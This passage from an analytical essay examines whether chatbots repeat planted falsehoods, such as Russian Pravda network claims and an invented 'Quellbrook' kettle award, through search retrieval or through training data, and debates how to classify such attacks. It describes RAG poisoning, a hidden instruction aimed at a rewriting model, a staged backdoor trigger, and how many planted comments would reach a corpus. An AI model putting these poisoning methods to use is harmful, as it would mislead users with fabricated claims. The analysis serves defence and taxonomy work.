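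Nobody has established where those answers came from. Two of NewsGuard's ten chatbots don't cite sources. In the other audit, Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot search or not, as it would for an ordinary user, so an answer without a link may or may not have used the web. They doubt that the models made up the false answers, because several chatbots gave the same ones, but chatbots guessing at yes-or-no questions would often agree by chance.

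Data voids and planting are also compatible explanations. The kettle page works in search because it fills a void. The researchers accept that a campaign could target voids, but they think Pravda would then concentrate on obscure stories instead of republishing nearly everything. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' intent, but the pages can fill a void even if nobody meant them to.

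NewsGuard agrees that data voids matter. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, writes in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news models can find. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that chatbots did well on heavily covered events, such as the Bucha massacre, and worse on obscure ones.

### Later audits

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. ISD asked each chatbot 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, which produced 300 answers. About 18% of the answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, and the share ranged from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for malicious ones. Only two links in the audit led to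 the Pravda network.

The questions covered broad subjects with plenty of other reporting, such as peace talks and refugees, so the low Pravda count fits the data-void explanation. Because the audit counted sources rather than false claims, it measured only retrieval. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

Three audits from 2026 tested other claims on newer models. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for putting false stories on credible-looking sites where chatbots with search will find them. That term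 describes the retrieval route, but the percentages don't separate false answers that came from search from those that came from training data.

Hovhannisyan and colleagues, from the Armenian outlet CivilNet, collected 504 chatbot answers on seven false or manipulative stories about Armenia. The chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of answers to leading ones. When the journalists told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, they produced it in 53.3% of answers. An average over the three styles would be about 22%, mostly because of the role-play prompts, which asked for propaganda.

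Eleven of the 12 false answers to neutral questions were about the artists who had supposedly criticised the prime minister. Fake videos of two rock singers had spread that story in March 2026. The journalists suggest that a model asked a neutral question repeats what it "knows from the internet", which could mean either its training data or live search results.

In leaked documents, the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm, describes creating tens of thousands of clone websites, partly so that the content would reach language models. The documents are more direct evidence of intent than anyone has for Pravda, but they don't show that the plan worked.

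GDI reported the highest rates, in October 2026. It chose claims that Russian-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered, then collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Both models repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in 48%, or 34% of all its answers. Claude's rate of repeating falsehoods could therefore be reported as about 70% or 20%, depending on whether the count includes answers that repeat a claim without presenting it as true.

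None of these audits shows that planted text changed a model's weights. The simplest improvement would be to ask every question many times, both with search on and with search off, and publish both sets of answers.

### Invented facts

Real propaganda is hard to trace because the same story usually has many sources. A fact invented for a test should be easier to trace because its author and the date it first appeared are known.

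The examples so far mostly point to retrieval. Germain's hot dog ranking appeared in chatbot answers within a day of publication, and bixonimania, the invented eye condition, appeared within about a month.

Russian propaganda has provided a similar test unintentionally. Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. The Danish military told NewsGuard that the story was false. In an article published that June, Sadeghi shows chatbots from You.com and Meta repeating it. Five months is again a short time for a claim to pass through a crawl, a training run and a release.

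Experiments have shown that models can learn invented facts in training, but the researchers put those facts into the training data themselves. Nobody appears to have traced an invented fact from a public web page into the weights of a commercial model.

A researcher could test whether planted pages had influenced a model through its training data by making up ten harmless awards for ten nonexistent products. The researcher would choose five at random, publish many pages about each, and keep the other five secret. When a new model came out, the researcher would turn search off and measure the probability the model assigned to each award. The secret awards would serve as a control, since outsiders don't have a copy of the model trained without the planted pages. There are 252 ways to choose five awards from ten, so if the model had learned nothing from the pages, the five published awards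 would rank as the five most probable by chance only once in 252 tries, or about 0.4% of the time.

The researcher would have to keep the hoax secret until the test was over. Bixonimania and the hot dog contest are now poor choices for such a test because news articles have explained the hoaxes, and a later model may learn from them that the claims are false.

### Fixing one route leaves the other

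If a search company blocks the Quellbrook's website, its chatbot stops retrieving the page, but a model that has trained on the page keeps whatever it learned. If a developer deletes the page from its training corpus, the next model won't learn the claim from that copy, but the current model stays the same and the live page can still reach answers through search.

A chatbot that repeats a false claim after a source is blocked may be finding the claim on another site rather than recalling it from training. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, according to Sadeghi, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other unreliable Russian sources instead. A developer who mistook this for a training problem might spend heavily on cleaning its training data without changing the answers.

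Fixing a false claim in a model's weights probably doesn't require a full retrain, though DFRLab writes that this is the only fix once harmful content is there. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the brand preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models, and a correction in the context can change an answer without changing the weights.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test of this second approach. One filter used ratings of 35,000 publishers to keep unreliable sites out of the answers. The other checked prompts and answers against a list of known false claims, and added NewsGuard's correction to the context when it found a match. On 30 prompts about Russian falsehoods, ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while the filtered system never repeated them.

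NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test seems to have used claims already on its list. The test shows that a correction works when somebody has written one, but a small fraud like the kettle award may never get one.

### Defences at the shared source

Both routes start with the same web pages, so a few checks could protect both if the people who run search and training share the results.

Domain lists are the easiest to share, because a company can remove the same sites from its search index and its training corpus. In *The Digital Poisoners*, the data researcher Brandizzi describes checking Common Crawl's archives from 2013 to 2024 for the Pravda network. Searching web addresses for "pravda" would have missed sites in the network such as Kherson-News.ru and included Pravda.ru, which belongs to somebody else, so Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 domains.

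Such lists go out of date when the network adds domains. They also miss the same stories on the sites that Pravda copies from, and on sites that copy or cite Pravda:

- Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.
- ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* documents links from hundreds of other pages.
- DFRLab found that most of the network's links on Wikipedia went to crimea-news.com, an address without "pravda" in it.

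No developer is going to block Wikipedia, but one could check or drop only its passages that link to a listed domain. This wouldn't catch a claim copied without a link.

Handling comments separately would stop a model from giving a stranger's comment more weight because it appears on a reputable page. A developer can strip comments before training, as Graf and colleagues recommend. A search company could also leave them out, or mark them so that the model can distinguish them from the article. Losing comments matters more in search, because users often want other people's opinions. This defence wouldn't help with the kettle page, which has no comments.

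**Comparing crawl snapshots** can reveal text added to an existing page. If a recipe from 2019 gains a sentence about the Quellbrook, a company could keep that sentence out of its search index and training corpus until it has been checked. But most additions to old pages are honest updates, and a new page has no earlier version to compare it with. In Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, about 23% of the pages were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

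The earliest snapshot that contains a claim proves that the claim was online by the date of the snapshot, even if the page carries a false date or has since disappeared.

The companies could settle many cases from their own records, which outsiders can't search. A company that logs the pages behind each answer can check whether the kettle page was in the context. A company can also search its training data for "Quellbrook". Finding the name there wouldn't prove that it affected the model, but finding no trace of it in the data from any stage of training would nearly rule out the training route.

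## Whether the double route undermines the division

Tracing a false answer to retrieval or to training is only useful if the difference matters. Security researchers similarly distinguish inference-time attacks from training-time attacks, but the kettle page is hard to classify because it may belong to both categories. Few people have directly argued about whether this undermines the division, so most of the arguments below are reconstructed from premises that various researchers accept.

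### One page in two classes

The simplest complaint is that the kettle page belongs in both halves:

1. A sound classification puts each attack in exactly one class.
2. Publishing the kettle page is one attack.
3. If a chatbot retrieves the page, this is an inference-time attack.
4. If a developer trains a model on the page, this is a training-time attack.
5. Both can happen.

Therefore, the division is not a sound classification of attacks.

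Danet comes closest to holding this view, since his "LLM grooming" covers both routes, but he doesn't argue that the usual division fails.

Premise 1 has a history in computer security. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a taxonomy to identify each vulnerability uniquely, as biologists assign each animal to one species. They showed that three earlier schemes could each classify the same two flaws in several ways, and looked for a more precise scheme.

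An early version of the training/inference division also made the two categories mutually exclusive, at least in its wording. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues called attacks "Causative" if they influence learning through the training data, and "Exploratory" if they exploit a system's mistakes without affecting training.

Their mathematics is more relaxed, which suggests an objection to the complaint. They model an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses procedures for producing data:

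- Exploratory game: the attacker chooses A_E, which produces the data that the trained system will face.
- Causative game: the attacker chooses A_E and also A_T, which produces training data.

A causative attacker can do everything an exploratory attacker can, so the kettle page would count as causative and each attack would still have one class. But that label describes only the training route, for which there is little evidence, and omits the retrieval route, which is known to work. The game also gives the attacker two choices, and the second, A_E, can depend on the result of training. Whoever wrote the kettle page had to make one choice for both routes, before next year's model existed.

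### Sorting routes instead of pages

Supporters of the division have a better reply, which is to reject premise 2. "Attack" can mean what the author did, which happened once, or a path from the text to an answer, and there may be several of those. On the second meaning:

1. "Training-time" and "inference-time" are names for routes by which text reaches an answer.
2. Retrieval and training are different routes.
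3. One page can take both.

Therefore, a page that gets both labels is no counterexample to the division.

This is a reconstruction, but NIST's taxonomy contains something similar. Vassilev and colleagues list some attack techniques several times because one technique can serve several goals. Indirect prompt injection, for example, appears under disrupting a system, making it give wrong output, and extracting private information, but these are still three different goals.

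The parallel isn't exact, because NIST repeats techniques across goals rather than across stages. NIST's formal definition of a stage also refers to when someone mounts the attack, and whoever wrote the kettle page mounted it only once. Premise 1 is therefore wrong as a reading of that definition, though it fits how NIST classifies RAG poisoning in practice.

In ordinary software security, some researchers state what they are sorting before choosing the classes. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* covers only flaws in software, whether or not anyone can currently exploit them, and leaves vulnerabilities and attacks to other schemes. A taxonomy of AI attacks could likewise specify that it sorts routes. The kettle page would then have two entries without undermining the division. If the taxonomy instead sorts what attackers do, the double route does undermine it.

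### One capability under two names

NIST also lists training data control and resource control as separate things an attacker might have. On the public web, that separation looks artificial:

1. Two capabilities are separate only if an attacker can have either one without the other.
2. Anyone who controls a public page controls material that a chatbot may read while answering, which is resource control.
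3. Anyone who controls a public page also controls material that a developer may train on, which is training data control.

Therefore, on the public web, these are not separate capabilities.

This argument is also a reconstruction, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) conflicts with premise 2. The paper describes pretraining as the stage an outsider can reach by putting text on the web, and it groups attacks on an agent's retrieval collection with those that need access ordinary web users don't have. That grouping is right for a company's private files, but an outsider needs no special access to publish a page that a chatbot searching the open web will read. Premise 2 therefore holds for public search, the only case the argument needs.

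Premise 3 has exceptions. If a newspaper allows search crawlers but refuses to let its pages be used for training, someone who plants a comment there gains resource control but no training data control, as long as companies comply. A false edit to Wikipedia that lasts just long enough to enter a scheduled copy gives training data control but very little resource control. The capabilities are therefore separate by premise 1's test, even on the public web.

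The double route still supports a narrower claim, that someone who publishes on their own site, open to every crawler, can get text both into training data and into a chatbot's search results. This could help with a backdoor. The attacker could publish pages that teach a model the trigger, wait for a new model trained on them, and then publish pages that contain the trigger for a chatbot to retrieve.

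### Chance and control

Perhaps the author of a web page doesn't really have training data control at all. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can post on the web and run publicly released filters, but can't see or change a developer's code, data or weights. They describe this attacker's influence on the training data as "indirect and probabilistic". Supporters of the division could build on that:

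1. A capability is something an attacker can count on.
2. Someone who plants a page can't determine whether a developer crawls it, keeps it and trains on it.
3. There is little evidence that text planted for search has changed any model's weights.

Therefore, planting text for search is an inference-time attack with a possible side effect, not a training-time attack as well.

Premise 2 comes from Graf and colleagues, but they would reject the conclusion because their paper argues that outsiders can poison pretraining data. Some of the support for premise 3 comes from DFRLab, which found Pravda pages in Common Crawl but could not test whether a model had learned from them. DFRLab also reports that the success of such campaigns varies "often by chance".

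Premise 1 proves too much, because retrieval is a matter of chance too. In the simulations with planted Reddit text, research agents named the invented product in only 22–37% of their reports. Repetition can also turn a small chance into a large one. If every attempt to plant a comment independently has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

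1 − (1 − 0.0013)ⁿ

The chance of getting at least one comment into the corpus reaches 95% at about 2,300 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 80 comments. One comment is unlikely to change a model, but by this calculation an attacker who targets enough pages can count on getting some text in, while the author of a single page about kettles can't.

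Premise 3 is true but doesn't support the conclusion. Limited evidence for a threat is a good reason to devote fewer resources to it, but it doesn't change what kind of threat it is. For example, a jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries is still an inference-time attack.

### The loop

Recycling suggests a different complaint, about the order of the stages:

1. The division assumes that training comes first and inference afterwards.
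2. Developers train new models on text that older models wrote or rewrote.
3. What happens at inference therefore feeds into training, which affects later inference.

Therefore, the stages form a loop, and "before" and "after" can't separate attacks.

This argument is also a reconstruction. Its best evidence is the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues, in which about two-thirds of planted brand claims survived a paraphrase by a model. Rewriting supports the argument because it belongs to both stages. When a model paraphrases the kettle page for a training corpus, the page is in that model's context, just as it would be in a search. The paraphrasing is inference for that model and data preparation for the model that will train on the result.

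The hidden line on the kettle page could matter more when a model rewrites the page than in an unrewritten corpus, where it is only a sample of text. The rewriting model might follow the line as an instruction and add extra praise for the Quellbrook to its paraphrase. Graf and colleagues didn't test instructions aimed at the rewriting model, so this is only a possibility.

The step from a loop to the conclusion is weak, however, because the loop runs through different models. If θ₁ stands for the older model's weights and θ₂ for the newer one's, then

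web₂ = web₁ + text written with θ₁

θ₂ = T(web₂, plus other data)

The older model's weights were already fixed when it wrote the text, and the newer model trained on that text later. For any one model, "before training" and "after training" still have clear meanings.

Barreno and colleagues treat repetition in the same way. Their attacker and defender can play the game many times and use what they learned in earlier rounds, but each round still has its own training and evaluation. In one example, a spam filter periodically retrains on the mail it receives. Before sending an advertisement for watches, a spammer sends a harmless message made of the same words in a different order. A filter that looks only at individual words can't distinguish the two messages, so it may learn to let the advertisement through. This works only if the filter retrains between the two messages, so the order of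 events matters even in a system that keeps learning.

Recycling shows that the label "training-time" is incomplete unless it specifies a model. But that is a small correction, and it applies to the kettle page even without recycling, so this is the weakest argument against the division.

### Blocking a source and stopping there

The division might also cause practical harm, even if it is logically sound:

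1. Security teams that hear "inference-time attack" look for a remedy at inference.
2. The usual remedy there is to block the source.
3. Blocking the source does nothing about copies already in training data.

Therefore, the label "inference-time" leads security teams to stop too early.

DFRLab supports premises 2 and 3, writing that a company can blacklist a domain at inference but has "no such remedy" for poisoned training data. Premise 1, which makes this argument a reconstruction, is a claim about how people behave and needs separate evidence.

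Research on RAG security offers a hint. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, collected 135 studies of attacks, defences and evaluations. They left out cases where a model only repeats what it memorised in training, since no external document carries the threat. This is a sensible limit for a survey of RAG, but it removes the training route from view. They also counted where attacks begin and where defences act:

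| Point in the system | Attacks that begin there | Defences that act there |
|---|---|---|
| The document collection, before retrieval | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| The context, after retrieval | 1 | 21 |
| Access to private documents | 16 | 19 |

The four defences in the top row check where documents came from or trace a bad answer to the text responsible. They could help with both routes, because a developer could also keep the same documents out of a training corpus. Most of the other defences against planted text act after a false document is in the collection. These are counts of research papers, so they don't show what companies do or whether the label "inference-time" contributed to this pattern.

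DFRLab is a counterexample to premise 1, since it drew the distinction and then looked for training data as well. Dropping the label could also make companies more likely to make the opposite mistake, cleaning their training data to fix a search problem. A team that blocks a site should pass the address to whoever builds the training corpus, and it can do that without renaming the attack.

### What merging the routes would lose

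The practical case for keeping the division starts from the same differences in remedy:

1. A distinction is worth keeping if it helps security teams decide what to do.
2. The retrieval and training routes differ in dose, delay, filtering and remedy.
3. These differences affect what a security team should do.

Therefore, merging the two classes would lose useful information.

| | Retrieval | Training |
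|---|---|---|
| Dose | One page can be enough | Probably many texts, and fine-tuning may remove most of the effect |
| Delay | A day or less | Months |
| Filtering | A search tool selects a few pages that fit the question | Developers discard most crawled pages, usually for reasons unrelated to truth |
| Remedy | Block or remove the page | Fine-tune the model, correct it in context, or retrain it |

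DFRLab makes the part of this argument about remedies, and the rest is a reconstruction. Danet's use of a single category shows the problem with merging the two routes. He claims that models assimilate text through RAG, and a company that took this literally might retrain a model because of a page it could have blocked.

Premise 2 is true of typical cases, but the differences within a class can be just as large. A page in a search index and a note in an assistant's saved memory both belong to the inference-time class, but they need different remedies. If grouping retrieval with training loses information, so does grouping a search index with saved memory. The argument therefore supports a finer division than the usual two classes.

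The division also applies only after the crawl, because when a company uses one crawl for search and training, both routes begin with the same stored copy.

### Which criterion each argument uses

Each argument relies on only some of the five criteria that the two labels combine:

| Argument | Side | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One page falls in both classes | Against | When the attacker acts, set against which process takes the text in |
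| Control of a page is both capabilities | Against | What the attacker controls |
| Recycling makes the stages a loop | Against | When the attacker acts, relative to a model's training |
| "Inference-time" leads teams to stop at blocking | Against | Where the influence stays |
| The labels sort routes, not pages | For | Which process takes the text in |
| The routes differ too much to merge | For | Which process takes the text in, where the influence stays, and when harm appears |
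| Training is a chance, not a power | For | What the attacker controls |

Most of the disagreement disappears once each side states its criterion for the division. Both sides can accept that the kettle page's author acted once and controlled one page, so neither action nor control separates the two routes. They can also accept that retrieval and training are different processes whose influence ends up in different places. NIST's definition therefore needs more revision than its practice, which mostly divides cases by process.

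Two factual disagreements remain. The first is over how likely text planted for search is to change a model's weights. DFRLab could repeat its test with Pravda's articles if it had a large open base model trained on web text from 2025. The second is over whether the labels affect what security teams do. Researchers could check how often teams that blocked a planted site also removed it from their training data.

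### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to let an incident have two labels. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, classified 50 real flaws and listed two of them a second time, in parentheses, under another category that also fitted. Xu and colleagues also give each study a primary label and, where needed, secondary ones. The kettle page would be labelled "inference-time, possibly also training-time", so a security team would at least know to check the training data.

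But secondary labels are easy to lose. Xu and colleagues leave them out of their totals, which is necessary to count each study once. If companies counted incidents that way, they would record every kettle page only as a retrieval problem. A team also can't tell from the two labels whether the text is in a search index or a user's saved memory.

A more thorough repair labels each route separately, by source, point of intake and place of storage. This resembles Landwehr and colleagues' main method, which was to record how each flaw entered a system, when it entered and where it was. They argued that a taxonomy has to fit the questions people want it to answer. A security team mostly wants to know what to remove, and from where:

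| Source | Point of intake | Place of storage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Quellbrook's website | Search | Search index, then the context | Block the site and update the index |
| The Quellbrook's website | Pretraining | Weights of a later model | Remove the page before training, or test and correct the model afterwards |
| The hidden line on the same website | An assistant's note-taking | One user's saved memory | Delete the note |
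| A shopping guide that repeats a chatbot's answer | Search | Search index, then the context | Find the guide by its claim, because blocking the Quellbrook's site won't catch it |

Each row describes one route, so the page can have several rows without contradiction. This is close to the unique ordered set of values that Bishop and Bailey wanted for each vulnerability.

The drawback is that the table would take work to compile. The guide would need another row if a developer trained on it, and a popular claim could need hundreds. Outsiders often can't fill in the pretraining row, because developers don't disclose which pages they used. The table also puts possible routes beside proven ones, but another column could mark each route as "observed" or "possible". That would address the objection that evidence for the training route is thin.

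The third repair adds a class above the existing two for threats that arrive through the public web. NIST treats data poisoning, but not RAG poisoning, as a supply chain problem, though the kettle page is outside material in both cases. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no single entity usually controls all the data used to train a large model, which makes it hard to say where a company's security perimeter lies. The same is true of the pages a search tool reads.

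Under this repair, the kettle page would be a public-web supply chain threat with two branches. Because both branches would belong to the same class, the search and training teams would have more reason to pool their domain lists and their checks on comments. Xu and colleagues call for more work on the admission and provenance of documents in RAG, and some of that work could then apply to training too.

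But a team can't tell from the shared class alone whether to update an index or test a model. The class would also exclude a false document that an employee slips into a company's private files, even though a retriever handles it just as it handles the kettle page. With route labels, the two attacks would differ only in their source.

| Repair | Label for the kettle page | What a security team learns | What it may miss |
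|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | Inference-time, possibly also training-time | To check the training data too | Where the text is, and any label that the totals leave out |
| Route labels | One row for each route | What to remove, and from where | Routes that only a developer can see |
| Shared class | Public-web supply chain, with two branches | Which checks could protect both routes | Which remedy to use, and similar attacks through private files |

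These repairs can work together, but route labels are the best choice for an organisation that will adopt only one, because it could work out the other two classifications from them but couldn't reconstruct the routes from either of the others. The point of intake in each row shows whether "training-time" or "inference-time" applies, and the source shows whether the text came from the public web.
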